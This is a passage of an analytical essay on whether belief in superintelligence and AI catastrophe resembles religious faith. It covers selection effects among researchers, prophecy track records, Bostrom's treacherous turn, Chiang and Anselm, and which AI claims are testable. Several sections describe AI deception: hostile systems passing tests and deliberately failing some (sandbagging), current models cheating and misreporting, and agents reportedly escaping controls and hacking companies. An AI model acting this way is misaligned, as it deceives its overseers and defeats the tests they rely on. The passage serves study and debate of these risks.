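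*Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* replies that selection also affects the whole profession. If students expect philosophy to be hostile to religion, religious students will tend to avoid it, so the atheist majority will partly reflect who stayed away. Suppose half of all potential philosophers are theists, which puts the starting odds at 1. By the same calculation, nonbelievers would have to be 4.3 times as likely as theists to become philosophers for the odds to fall to 0.233 without anyone changing their mind. That is a weaker effect than the tenfold one among specialists, but nobody seems to have measured it, and the starting figure of one half is only a guess.

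The essay adds that most great philosophers of the past, from Plato to Leibniz, believed in some kind of god. This is weak evidence, because for much of that time a philosopher who openly denied God could lose a job or even be executed. But the basic reply is fair. An atheist who discounts the specialists because of selection can't then treat the other philosophers as neutral.

### What the same sum would need for AI

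Nobody has the data to do this calculation for safety specialists. That would require a survey asking safety specialists and the larger group they came from the same question in the same words. The 2023 AI Impacts survey covered the larger group, and 38% of the AI researchers in it gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. If 90% of safety specialists did the same (an invented figure), the odds of a specialist being this worried would be 9 to 1, compared with 0.61 to 1 for AI researchers. For selection alone to explain that difference, worried researchers would have to be about 15 times as likely as other researchers to specialise in safety.

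The larger group is also hard to define. Philosophers of religion are all philosophers, but safety specialists can come from AI research, philosophy, policy or physics. It might be better to compare safety specialists with everyone who has studied the arguments carefully. If 70% of those people were worried, the ratio would fall from 15 to about 4. The answer would then depend more on the choice of comparison group than on what the specialists believe.

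Finally, the survey would have to follow people from before they entered the field and include those who later left, since a specialist who stops believing in the danger has a good reason to find another job. De Cruz's figures lack this information, and a survey of current safety specialists would too.

### Selection among the people who build AI

Selection can also work in the other direction, because people who think advanced AI could kill everyone may refuse to build it, just as a pacifist may refuse to design weapons. If 30% of computer science graduates thought AI was very dangerous, and they were half as likely as the others to go into AI research, only about 18% of AI researchers would hold that view. A survey of AI researchers would then understate how worried computer science graduates are, even if everyone answered honestly.

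The effect could be smaller than this, or reversed, because some worried people join AI companies hoping to make the technology safer. The effect also depends on which question the researchers are asked. Someone who thinks machines will never be very intelligent has less reason to work on them, so AI researchers may be more likely than other scientists to believe that superintelligence is possible. A career in AI could therefore attract people who expect powerful machines and put off those who fear them, although safety work would attract people who both expect and fear them.

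For most AI researchers, though, the selection is probably weak. A belief can distort the make-up of a group only if it influences who joins, and many people go into AI for the mathematics, the salary or a practical problem such as reading mammograms. Few of the researchers in the 2023 AI Impacts survey had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive, so their opinions on it can't have influenced their choice of career much. They resemble philosophers of language, who rarely chose their subject because of what they think about God. This makes AI researchers a less biased sample than safety specialists, but this is because most of them have not studied the question. The selection may have become stronger since ChatGPT appeared, because students now hear claims about superintelligence before they choose a field.

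Selection has a harder time explaining why people change their minds against their career interests. Geoffrey Hinton came to fear advanced AI only after decades of work on neural networks, so his choice of career can't be the reason for his fear. *Does It Matter What Philosophers Think?* makes similar use of Antony Flew, a famous atheist philosopher who came to believe in a god late in life. But conversions like these become famous because they are surprising, so a few of them are weak evidence of which way most people move. In De Cruz's sample of philosophers of religion, changes toward and away from belief nearly cancel out. Nobody has counted how many AI researchers became worried and how many stopped worrying.

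## Arguments that belief in superintelligence resembles religious belief

Critics also compare belief in superintelligence itself to religious belief, often by joking about "the Rapture of the nerds", a phrase that the novelists Cory Doctorow and Charles Stross used as the title of a 2012 novel. (In the Rapture, as many evangelical Christians understand it, God takes the faithful up to heaven.) Critics who make the joke may mean that the prediction of superintelligence sounds like failed prophecies, that people believe it without evidence, or that its defenders argue the way some theologians do. These are separate charges, and a good reply to one may not answer the others.

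### The record of prophecy

Some critics, including a few within effective altruism, think that warnings about superintelligence have the same form as a stranger's prophecy that God is coming to earth, perhaps in 20 years and perhaps in 200, and that people will live in paradise if they prepare and all die if they don't. Most listeners would give such a prophecy almost no weight, because people have made similar ones for thousands of years and none has come true. These critics think the warnings deserve the same response. They are also unpersuaded by surveys of people who believe the warnings, since a survey of a prophet's followers would also have found wide agreement.

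A standard formula, Laplace's rule of succession, gives a rough idea of how sceptical failed prophecies should make someone. Under this rule, an event that has never happened in n opportunities has a 1 ÷ (n + 2) chance of happening at the next one. After 200 failed prophecies, the next would have a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5%.

*The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* compares AI researchers with climate scientists and with evangelical Christians who expect the end times. The author, an undergraduate in philosophy and religious studies, thinks that people who predict the end of the world have to show how their prediction differs from the failed ones and why the difference makes it more credible. Climate scientists can do this. A review of 17 climate models published between 1970 and 2000 found that all of them correctly projected warming and that 10 got the amount about right.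 Evangelicals who rely on the Bible have no such record. The author groups AI researchers with the evangelicals because they lack comparable data and have often promised too much. One example is Japan's Fifth Generation project, an AI programme that ran from 1981 to 1992, cost the government $850 million and achieved little.

The essay criticizes Toby Ord's book *The Precipice*, in which Ord estimated a 10% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, compared with about 0.1% for climate change. Ord cited the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which AI researchers gave an even chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2061. If the researchers' forecasts are no better than an evangelist's, the survey shouldn't persuade anyone.

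Readers of the essay objected that it compared different kinds of forecast. Climate scientists have correctly predicted temperatures, but nobody has yet confirmed a prediction that climate change will destroy civilisation. AI researchers have also made forecasts about the next few years, and one reader listed advances that came sooner than expected, such as a Google program's victory over the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The author hadn't known about these and agreed that they made the risk from AI somewhat more credible. Forecasters have gone on underestimating AI since then, so the field's predictions no longer fail only by being too optimistic. They have still been wrong in both directions, which is a much worse record than that of climate models.

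Another reader pointed out that a scientist first proposed the greenhouse effect in 1824, long before anyone had evidence that people were warming the planet. The proposal rested on physics rather than prophecy, which shows that a prediction can be credible before it has a track record if a good theory supports it. It is less clear whether such a theory supports predictions of superintelligence, since no theory of intelligence is as well established as the physics of heat.

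The record of failed prophecies is also less informative about extinction than it looks. As *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* itself observes, nobody can look back on a history in which humanity died out. Anyone who checks the record will therefore find that every prediction of extinction has failed, however dangerous the past was. This problem doesn't apply to prophecies of a messiah or a paradise, because people would have been there to see them come true.

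The most common reply is that the critics have chosen the wrong reference class. Superintelligence may sound like a god, but it would be a technology, and some alarming warnings about new dangers have been right:

- In 1942 a physicist could have warned that atomic weapons were coming, in 10 years or in 100, and that they might end humanity.
- In January 2020 a doctor could have warned that a new disease might kill 0.1% or 10% of the people who caught it, and that it would spread around the world unless a whole province locked down at once.
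- In 1519 an Aztec scout could have reported that strangers had landed from giant ships. A ruler who ignored the report because priests were often wrong about the gods would have made a terrible mistake. The Spaniards and their local allies took the capital two years later.

The Aztec example fits best, since a small group with better technology overcame a much larger society. If some priests took the strangers for a returning god, it also shows that people can interpret a real danger in religious terms. But people who offer these examples know how each one ended. A fair sample would include false alarms, such as the swine flu epidemic that American officials feared in 1976. The government vaccinated over 40 million people, and the epidemic never came. The physicist's warning was also only half right, because the bombs arrived within three years but humanity has survived.

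No rule determines which reference class is correct, so it seems sensible to use more than one. Someone who gives equal weight to failed prophecies, at 0.5%, and expert warnings about new dangers, at perhaps 10%, would start with a probability of about 5%. The 10% is a guess, but almost any reasonable figure for expert warnings would contribute more to the average than the 0.5% does. The prophecy argument can therefore justify initial scepticism, but not a probability close to zero.

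The argument is stronger against deference. If people who announce the arrival of godlike beings have always been wrong, an outsider shouldn't accept such an announcement on someone's word. The same applies to religious prophets. But most Christians have never predicted that the world was about to end, and they aren't responsible for those who did.

### The charge of fideism

Fideism is the view that people should believe some things without evidence, or even against it. The Danish philosopher Søren Kierkegaard is the usual example of a fideist. In *Belief in The Singularity is Fideistic* (2011), Selmer and Alexander Bringsjord of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute argue that people who expect a singularity are fideists, whether they realise it or not.

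Bringsjord and Bringsjord consider three possible bases for believing in something momentous and unseen, such as God or a coming singularity. A rationalist requires a deductive argument for it, an empiricist requires direct perception of it, and a fideist requires neither. They conclude that belief in a singularity rests on faith, because nobody has perceived one and they think the deductive arguments for one fail. They add that what people can perceive counts against the belief, since a bright toddler converses far better than any machine.

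Bringsjord and Bringsjord compare belief in superintelligence with fideism, not with religion in general. They note that religious thinkers such as Descartes, Pascal and Leibniz regarded fideism as little more than wishful thinking. They complain that believers in a singularity fall short of the standards that much of religion sets for itself.

The toddler example now counts against their argument. As of 2026, AI systems hold conversations far beyond any toddler's ability and have solved famous open problems in mathematics. These successes should be at least weak evidence for a singularity if the failures of machines were evidence against one in 2011.

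The three categories also leave out most reasoning about the future. No one can perceive the climate of 2100 or deduce it with certainty, but a climate scientist who forecasts it from measurements and models isn't relying on faith. Bringsjord and Bringsjord accept weaker versions of rationalism, in which a good argument can take the place of a proof, so they have to show that the arguments for superintelligence fail even that standard.

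David Chalmers, one of the philosophers behind the PhilPapers Survey, set out such an argument in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He later defended it against 26 commentaries in *The Singularity: A Reply*. It has three premises, each of which allows for something to prevent the outcome, such as a catastrophe or a decision not to build the next system:

1. People will create AI as intelligent as humans within centuries.
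2. If they do, AI more intelligent than any human will follow within decades.
3. If that happens, there will soon be AI that is as far beyond the smartest humans as humans are beyond mice.

The conclusion that there will be superintelligence unless something prevents it follows deductively from the premises, so the only question is whether they are true. Chalmers supports the first premise mainly by arguing that people will eventually be able to simulate a brain in enough detail to reproduce its intelligence. He supports the second by pointing out that people can usually extend the methods that produce a technology, and the third by arguing that more intelligent systems will be correspondingly better at designing intelligent systems. He wanted anyone who rejects the conclusion to have to say which premise is false. By his count, seven of the commentaries were thoroughly sceptical, but only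 three of the seven dealt with his arguments in detail.

In one of the three, Selmer Bringsjord argued that an ordinary computer can never create a machine of a more powerful mathematical class, so ordinary AI can't lead to superintelligence. Chalmers answered that superintelligence may not need a more powerful class. If human minds work like ordinary computers, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, which may also include minds far more intelligent than Einstein's. Chalmers's answer seems right, and the exchange shows that the two were arguing about evidence and logic rather than asking each other to have faith.

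A reader in the forum thread *Charlie Stross: Federov's Rapture* made the simpler objection to the Bringsjords' argument that fideists think they don't need evidence, whereas most people who expect a singularity think they need it and have it. The reader concluded that "the worst they can be is wrong".

If researchers who expect superintelligence believed in it on faith, as the charge of fideism holds, their opinions would be worthless to an outsider, because they would have no evidence to pass on. The charge may be true of some enthusiasts, though it doesn't fit the typical survey respondent, who may have little evidence about when superintelligence might arrive but hardly has a passionate faith in it.

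### Hidden reasons and hidden goals

John Danaher, a lecturer in law who also writes about the philosophy of religion, makes a narrower comparison in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015). He thinks one step in Nick Bostrom's argument has the same structure as a well-known defence of belief in God. He says he wants to help people who worry about AI strengthen their case by finding its faults, not to ridicule them.

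The defence is a reply to the problem of evil, which starts from the premise that a perfectly good and all-powerful God would allow suffering only if some greater good required it. The philosopher William Rowe asks readers to imagine a deer that dies in agony in a forest fire, with nobody there to see it. Rowe argues that its suffering seems to serve no greater good, so it probably serves none, and therefore God probably doesn't exist.

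Sceptical theists argue that even if something seems to serve no purpose, people can't conclude that it serves none, because they know only a small part of what is good and bad and of how these things are connected. God would know all of it and might have reasons that people can't understand.

Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence could become more powerful than all of humanity, might have almost any goal, and would probably want resources that people need to live. Critics can answer that people should keep the AI in a closed environment, test it many times and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom replies that a sufficiently intelligent hostile AI would realise that good behaviour was the way to get out. It would cooperate until people could no longer stop it and then pursue its real goal, a change Bostrom calls the treacherous turn. It might also fail some tests on purpose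 so that people underestimated its abilities.

Danaher points out that sceptical theists and Bostrom both refuse to infer how things are from how they seem, because a much greater mind may have plans that people can't see. Sceptical theists conclude that apparent evils may be for the best, while Bostrom warns that something that looks good may turn out to be deadly.

Religious thinkers have also considered whether a very intelligent being would have to be good. Richard Swinburne, a Christian philosopher, has argued that a being who knew everything might therefore be perfectly good. Danaher has some sympathy for the same idea about AI, that if there are objective moral truths, a more intelligent system may be more likely to discover and act on them. Bostrom thinks intelligence and goals are independent, so a superintelligent machine could have making paperclips as its only goal.

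#### The cost of suspicion

Critics say that sceptical theism makes moral decisions impossible. Suppose a sceptical theist finds a small child tied to a tree and bleeding to death. Nearly everyone would say the theist should save the child. But if terrible suffering may serve a greater good that nobody can see, it seems the theist can't know whether a rescue would do good or harm. Sceptical theists have replied to this objection, and Danaher doesn't say who is right.

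Danaher thinks Bostrom's reasoning may have a similar drawback. If an AI's good behaviour is never a reason to trust it, people should treat every AI with "deep and, arguably, paralysing suspicion". On that reasoning, a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. His examples in 2015 were Google's self-driving car and IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz.

Danaher sees two ways to respond and does not choose between them. One is to treat the result as absurd and conclude that the idea of the treacherous turn is flawed. People rely on past behaviour all the time, and someone who refuses to do so with AI resembles David Hume's sceptic, who doubts that the sun will rise tomorrow because past sunrises don't prove it. The other is to accept the result, in which case Bostrom isn't worried enough and people should stop all AI research now.

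There are many positions between these two responses, because past behaviour is good evidence in some situations and poor evidence in others. In September 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Passing the test was no evidence that a car was clean, but the regulators didn't have to doubt everything they knew about cars. They needed a test that the software wouldn't detect, and researchers had provided one by measuring exhaust fumes on the road.

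The disagreement about AI comes down to how likely a hostile system would be to pass a given test. Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI is hostile, and a harmless AI always passes. By Bayes' rule, the chance that an AI is hostile after it has passed depends on how often a hostile one would pass:

| Chance that a hostile AI passes | Chance that an AI that passed is hostile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 20% |
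| 50% | 11% |
| 10% | 2.4% |

The test is useless only in the first row. Bostrom gives good reasons to think that a superintelligent system would belong in that row, but his reasons don't show that every weaker system does. Today's AI systems sometimes cheat and misreport their work, so suspicion of them is less absurd than suspicion of Watson was. But people have caught them doing this, which suggests that current systems don't yet deceive their testers perfectly.

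Danaher's comparison affects how much authority AI researchers have. A researcher's twenty years of building AI systems without any of them turning on people would normally count for a lot. If Bostrom is right, it is very weak evidence about how a system intelligent enough to plan a treacherous turn would behave. But safety specialists are wrong to dismiss that experience if his reasoning is absurd.

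### Chiang and Anselm's proof

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang compared the intelligence explosion with a famous proof of God's existence in an essay for the *New Yorker*, "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". The Mac Observer's *The Singularity* summarises the essay as saying that a singularity is similar to an ontological argument, meaning an argument that tries to establish God's existence from the definition of God alone. Anselm of Canterbury gave the best-known one in the eleventh century:

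1. God is by definition the greatest being that anyone can conceive of.
2. A being that exists in reality is greater than one that exists only in the mind.
3. If God existed only in the mind, people could conceive of a greater being, namely one just like God that also existed in reality.
4. That would contradict the definition, so God exists in reality.

The monk Gaunilo replied that the same reasoning would prove the existence of the greatest conceivable island. Later critics have mostly agreed that a definition can describe what something would be like if it existed, but can't make it exist. Some modern philosophers, including Alvin Plantinga, have defended more careful versions of the argument.

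I. J. Good's 1965 argument also begins with a definition, of a machine that far surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion.

Good argued about what would happen if someone built the machine, and did not try to prove from its definition that it must exist. He separately predicted that people would probably build it before the end of the twentieth century. That prediction was wrong, but unlike anything in Anselm's proof, it could be refuted by evidence.

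The comparison works better against the second half of Good's argument. A machine that is better than any human at designing machines can improve on itself only if a better machine is possible and not too hard to find, and the definition guarantees neither. Chiang asks how far anyone can optimise a system for every possible situation, including those it has never met. Some improvement is presumably possible, but an explosion requires much more. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), which defends the idea of an intelligence explosion, concedes that the possibility of further improvement is still speculation and calls this probably the strongest objection.

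The philosopher Catherine Stinson, in *Raising an AI Teenager*, reaches a similar conclusion without mentioning Anselm. She describes the intelligence explosion as a slippery slope that has to stay slippery all the way down. Each generation of AI must be able to build a more capable one, and its practical and social skills must improve along with its programming. A machine that wanted to turn the world into paperclips would have to run mines, ports and power stations, or persuade people to run them, and Stinson doubts that skill at programming would bring these abilities. This is a good objection to an explosion that begins with programming and ends in world domination, but it is weaker against one limited to AI research, which needs fewer of these skills.

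In a commentary on Chalmers, the computer scientist Drew McDermott put the doubt in mathematical form. Each improvement might be smaller than the one before. If the first adds one unit of intelligence, the second half a unit and the third a quarter, the total gain never reaches two units, however many generations follow. Chalmers replied that he had defined each step as being at least a certain minimum size, which rules this series out. He accepted that a critic could still deny that machines will be able to take such steps. Chiang's comparison is most useful here, because defining the steps doesn't show that any human or machine will be able to take them.

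A blog post from Princeton CITP, the university's centre for information technology policy, asks what would happen if designing machines were like playing chess, where each further gain in skill takes much more computing power than the last. It supposes that intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm:

dI/dt = c × log I

where I is intelligence, t is time and c is a constant. A machine that went from 100 units of intelligence to 10,000 would then improve only twice as fast as before, because the logarithm of 10,000 is twice that of 100. If the rate were proportional to intelligence itself (r = 1 in Ord's model), the machine would improve a hundred times as fast. The post's author finds diminishing returns of this kind very plausible but says that nobody can be sure. The estimates of r that Chan and colleagues cite are above 1, which points the other way, though they come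 from research that people still mostly directed.

If Chiang is right, agreement among researchers who accept Good's argument adds little evidence for its conclusion, because they have all accepted the same mistake. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion. Many Christians think Anselm's proof fails and believe in God for other reasons. Similarly, someone could reject Good's argument and still think an intelligence explosion is likely because of how AI research has gone.

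### Apocalyptic themes in writing about AI

Robert Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, traces some popular ideas about AI to Judaism and Christianity. Geraci, a scholar of religion, mainly studied books by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil, who both predicted that people would copy, or "upload", their minds into machines. He compared them with ancient texts about the end of the world, such as the Book of Revelation, and found the same structure:

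| | Ancient Jewish and Christian texts | Moravec and Kurzweil |
|---|---|---|
| What is wrong now | Evil makes good people suffer | Bodies limit what people can learn, and then die |
| What will put it right | God, and soon | The evolution of technology, and soon |
| The world to come | A kingdom free of evil | A virtual world of machines and uploaded minds |
| New bodies | Glorified, like those of angels | Robotic or virtual |
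| The dead | God will raise them | Computers will simulate them |

Moravec and Kurzweil treat progress as inevitable, much as the ancient writers treated God's plan, though neither relies on God. Kurzweil has called his work a spiritual quest and written of the need for a new religion.

Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto finds sacred power in natural and manufactured objects as well as in gods. When Japanese factories first installed industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals for them and workers offered flowers. The roboticist Minoru Asada says Japanese people tend to think of machines as friends or partners. Geraci concludes that a culture's religious background affects how people imagine and receive robots, and that the Western story about AI is one of several possible stories.

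The parallels are real, but they fit Kurzweil much better than the typical AI researcher, because a researcher can expect superintelligence without expecting to live forever in a computer. Uploading also raises a philosophical problem that superintelligence doesn't. If a machine ran a perfect copy of a living person's mind, there would be two of them, and the copy would not obviously be the same person. Someone who trusts an upload to save them from death is therefore assuming that the copy would be them, as well as that the technology will work.

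The religious sources also lack the central idea of an intelligence explosion, which is that machines could design better machines. Chalmers notes that very few of the theological works and science fiction stories that people cite as forerunners describe this. Moravec and Kurzweil may have borrowed their picture of paradise from religion, but Good's argument doesn't seem to have come from there.

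Some religious thinkers reject the resemblance. Geraci and Robinson report that Noreen Herzfeld has argued that the promises of a posthuman future mostly conflict with what Christianity means by transcendence, and that Hava Tirosh-Samuelson has criticised those promises from a Jewish perspective. Believers may well object to equating life as software with what religion promises.

In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI sooner than other respondents did. If Judaism and Christianity were the main reason that researchers expect powerful machines, one would expect researchers from other cultures to be more sceptical. The survey is an imperfect test of Geraci's theory, because HLMI is not an apocalypse and Asia has many religions, including Christianity. But it makes religious upbringing an unlikely explanation for most researchers' forecasts.

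Other critics suggest that the appeal comes from fear of death, which religion and uploading both promise to overcome. That may explain some people's enthusiasm, but Armstrong and Sotala looked for a tendency to predict that AI will arrive just in time to save the predictor's own life and found no sign of it.

### Where a belief comes from

Even a complete account of why people came to believe something does not show that it is false. Philosophers call the mistake of thinking it does the genetic fallacy. Charles Stross, for example, traced modern ideas about a singularity to Nikolai Fyodorov, a nineteenth-century Russian Orthodox librarian. Readers in a discussion thread called this guilt by association, and one asked whether all geometers must be vegetarians because Pythagoras was one.

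The Big Bang theory is a real example of a scientific theory that resembled a religious belief. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Belgian physicist and Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had begun as a single "primeval atom". This resembled the account of creation in Genesis, and the astronomer Fred Hoyle, who later gave the theory its name, suspected that it brought that account into physics. But in 1965 astronomers reported faint radiation from every direction in the sky, which the Big Bang explained and Hoyle's rival theory did not. The radiation was there regardless of Lemaître's religion or Hoyle's dislike of it.

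Explaining why people hold a belief does not show that the belief is false. Sigmund Freud thought that people believe in God because they want a protective father. He may have been right about many of them, but a God could exist even if everyone believed for that reason. Olsen's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* reports an interview in which Chiang said that most anxieties about technology are really anxieties about how capitalism will use it. Even if that is true, the technology could still be dangerous.

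The origin of a belief matters when the fact that someone holds it is used as evidence that it is true. A thermometer stuck at 20 degrees may happen to be right, but nobody can learn the temperature from it. A person's testimony has the same weakness if they would have believed the claim whether or not it was true.

Suppose an outsider thinks superintelligence has a 10% chance of arriving this century, then learns that a certain researcher expects it to. If the researcher had a 90% chance of believing this were it true and a 30% chance were it false, the outsider should raise the estimate to 25%. Now suppose the researcher badly wants to live forever, and so had an 80% chance of believing it even if it were false. The outsider should then raise the estimate only to about 11%. The researcher may be equally intelligent and sincere in both cases.

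Several opinions can also count as one if they share an origin. Chalmers writes that as a graduate student in the early 1990s he had the impression that he had thought of the intelligence explosion himself. He now thinks others had probably influenced him, and he had certainly come across Moravec's book. If many researchers took the idea from the same few books, Goldman's point about followers applies to their agreement. It also applies to agreement among sceptics who learned from the same teachers that the singularity is a religion for nerds.

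Kurzweil's hope of immortality is relevant only for outsiders who can't follow Chalmers's three premises well enough to judge them directly. They have to rely on someone else's judgment, and should give Kurzweil's less weight because of that hope.

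## Whether evidence can settle either question

Some claims about superintelligence are easier to test than the existence of God, but others are nearly as hard. For the first kind, people who reject the comparison with religion have a good objection. They often point out that superintelligence is a prediction about machines, so people will notice if it arrives, and belief in it should fade if it keeps failing to arrive. Believers and atheists, by contrast, have argued over much the same evidence for centuries, and neither side has won.

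### Flew's gardener

In 1950 the philosopher Antony Flew, then an atheist, challenged religious believers to say what would prove them wrong. His paper *Theology and Falsification* begins with a parable about two explorers who find a jungle clearing full of flowers and weeds. One thinks a gardener tends it and the other disagrees. They keep watch and see nobody, so the believer suggests the gardener is invisible. They put up an electric fence and patrol with bloodhounds, but nothing touches the fence and the dogs never bark. The believer then adds that the gardener can't feel shocks and has no scent. The sceptic asks how this gardener differs from an imaginary one.

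Flew thought religious claims often lose their content in the same way. Someone says that God loves people as a father loves his children, then sees a child dying of throat cancer and adds that God's love is not like human love. Each qualification protects the claim but removes some of its content, until none is left. Flew called this death by "a thousand qualifications". He reasoned that asserting something means denying its opposite, so a person who can't name anything that would make a claim false hasn't asserted anything.

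Flew debated this with the philosopher R. M. Hare and the theologian Basil Mitchell, as *Antony Flew on religious language* recounts. Hare thought that some beliefs are outlooks people bring to the evidence, like a driver's trust that the steering column won't turn to rubber. Mitchell said that believers do count suffering as evidence against God but don't treat it as decisive, as a resistance fighter might keep trusting a comrade who sometimes seems to help the enemy.

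Mitchell was probably right about many believers. Most philosophers also no longer think that a claim has to be refutable to mean something. But a weaker version of Flew's challenge survives as a rule of probability. If H is a claim and E is a possible piece of evidence, then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The probability of a hypothesis before anyone looks for a piece of evidence is an average of what it would be after finding the evidence and after not finding it. So if finding the evidence would raise the probability, not finding it must lower it. A believer who counts a recovery after prayer as evidence for God has to count a failure to recover as evidence against, even if only slightly. An atheist who counts suffering as evidence against God has to accept that a world without suffering would be evidence for God.

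In 2006 the cardiologist Herbert Benson and colleagues published a trial of prayer with 1,802 heart bypass patients. Among patients who did not know whether strangers were praying for them, 52% of those who were prayed for had complications, compared with 51% of those who were not. Many Christians had never expected God to cooperate with an experiment, so the result counts only against the belief that he would. Anyone who first said that God would not cooperate after seeing the result was doing what the explorer did.

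Flew came to believe in a god late in life, partly because of the complexity of DNA. *Antony Flew and his famous atheist article* (2011) mentions a dispute about whether his mind was failing by then, but considers his mind sound enough for the change to be genuine. Most biologists think evolution explains the complexity of DNA, so the evidence that persuaded Flew has not settled the question for other people.

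### Hick's road

John Hick, a British philosopher and theologian, replied to Flew that some Christian claims can be verified, though only after death. In his parable, which Peped's *Extract 4* (2012) reprints, two men travel the same road. One believes it leads to the Celestial City and the other believes it leads nowhere. Neither has been this way before, and nothing they meet on the road settles the argument, but when they turn the last corner it will be clear which of them was right.

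This test can confirm belief in life after death but cannot refute it. If Christians are right, they will find out, but if death is the end, nobody will be there to learn that the atheists were right. Hick compared this to the claim that three sevens in a row appear somewhere in the decimals of pi, which people could confirm by finding them but could never refute by failing to find them. At one point Hick thought that meeting an all-powerful and wholly evil being after death could refute Christianity, but he left this out of a later edition of his book.

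In *God and Verification*, Mavrodes discusses criticism of Hick's reply from the philosopher Kai Nielsen, who denied that Hick had shown claims about God to be meaningful statements of fact. Another problem is that someone who woke up after death would still have to work out whether the being they met was God. The reply also doesn't help anyone decide now. Hick himself, in *Eschatological Verification Reconsidered* (1977), called the world "religiously ambiguous" because people can experience it either religiously or not.

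On Hick's road, only the believer can ever discover that he was right. The same is true of the claim that superintelligence will arrive one day, since building one would confirm it but no number of years without one would refute it. With the claim that superintelligence would kill everyone, only the sceptic can discover that he was right, because nobody would be left to confirm the claim if it were true.

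### What people can test beforehand

Many claims about AI are easier to test than either of these:

| Claim | What would count against it | When people could know |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to do a certain task by a certain date | It still can't on that date | On the date |
| Automated research is speeding up AI progress | Progress is no faster than before, or has another cause | Within a year or two |
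| AI systems misbehave in ways that developers can't easily fix | Newer systems behave well in realistic tests | With each new system |
| Full automation of AI research leads to an intelligence explosion | Progress stays steady after full automation | After companies have automated the research |
| A superintelligent system would turn on people | It has the chance and doesn't | After someone has built it |

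METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has already tested the claim about automated research by spending 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网, gives the results. METR combined many test scores into one and estimated that Anthropic's models had gained about 29 points a year since October 2025, compared with 15 before. That is 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026.

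METR could have found no acceleration, so its result is real evidence that progress has sped up. The cause is much less certain. METR concluded that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not explain the change, but its public report omits the evidence for this conclusion, so outsiders cannot check it. *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) suggests that computing power for experiments is a likely cause. Tadepalli also points out that METR studied only AI research. A system could be superhuman at that and still lack the data it needs to excel in other fields.

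Misbehaviour by AI systems is easy to observe but harder to interpret. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), which shares its title with a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares, looks back on a year in which AI agents escaped OpenAI's controls and hacked other companies. Such incidents support Yudkowsky and Soares's view that developers can't reliably control what they build. A year without incidents would then have to count against that view, but only slightly if the systems were capable of what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its developers.

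Sceptics have to be consistent too, so if they cite the friendliness of today's AI systems as a reason not to worry, they should also count the break-ins as evidence.

### Irving and the tests that come too late

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, previously worked on AI safety at OpenAI and DeepMind. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, an essay for TIME, Irving (2026) puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. He gives this as a rough figure, to convey that several basic disputes about AI are still open, and he expects them to stay open until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants a pause in AI development now.

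Irving thinks an AI system would need only four skills to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of the essay, lists them as hacking, persuasion, hiding its thoughts from people, and planning and coordination between agents. People can test AI systems for all four today, and Irving says the skills are close to what AI companies deliberately train for. But these tests don't show whether a superintelligent system would use the skills against people.

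Geoffrey Irving explained the difficulty in an interview, *Geoffrey Irving on how to solve alignment*. As long as people are better than AI systems at judging the systems' work, people can usually spot mistakes and correct them. Once the systems are better at judging it, they will increasingly provide the feedback that trains their successors. All the existing evidence comes from before that change.

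Irving's example of good behaviour failing to carry over to a new task is Sparrow, a DeepMind model from about 2022. It had learned to avoid racist statements when answering factual questions, but when the team also trained it to write poetry, it wrote racist poems. People could see the problem by reading the poems, but with a superintelligent system they might miss it or notice it too late. Irving adds that a failed attempt to make AI more capable produces a weak model, and developers can try again, whereas a bad enough failure of control may be irreversible.

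Irving has disagreed about this with Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, since they worked together at OpenAI. When they sketched their positions on blackboards in 2018 or 2019, Amodei expected that a model trained on good behaviour would go on behaving well as it grew, and Irving thought something might change above human level. AI has improved greatly since then, but neither has had to give up his position, because there is still no evidence from above human level.

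Irving is right that the decisive test may come too late, but open disputes don't by themselves justify a figure of 50%. Suppose three disputes, about what AI will be able to do, what it will want and how people will respond, are each a coin flip. The chance that everyone dies is 12.5% if all three have to go badly, and 87.5% if any one is enough. A preacher can also warn that unbelievers will learn the truth too late to repent. A late test is a reason to take precautions against a danger that is already fairly likely, but it isn't evidence of the danger. Irving's case is better than the preacher's because people can check much of it now, such as the four skills.

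### Who changed their minds

Testable claims are of little use to outsiders if researchers ignore the results. In November 2026 the news site Defense One reported that experts think superintelligence may arrive as soon as 2027 (Croxton 2026, *‘I was seriously wrong’*). By then, several well-known people had revised their forecasts, though not all in the same direction.

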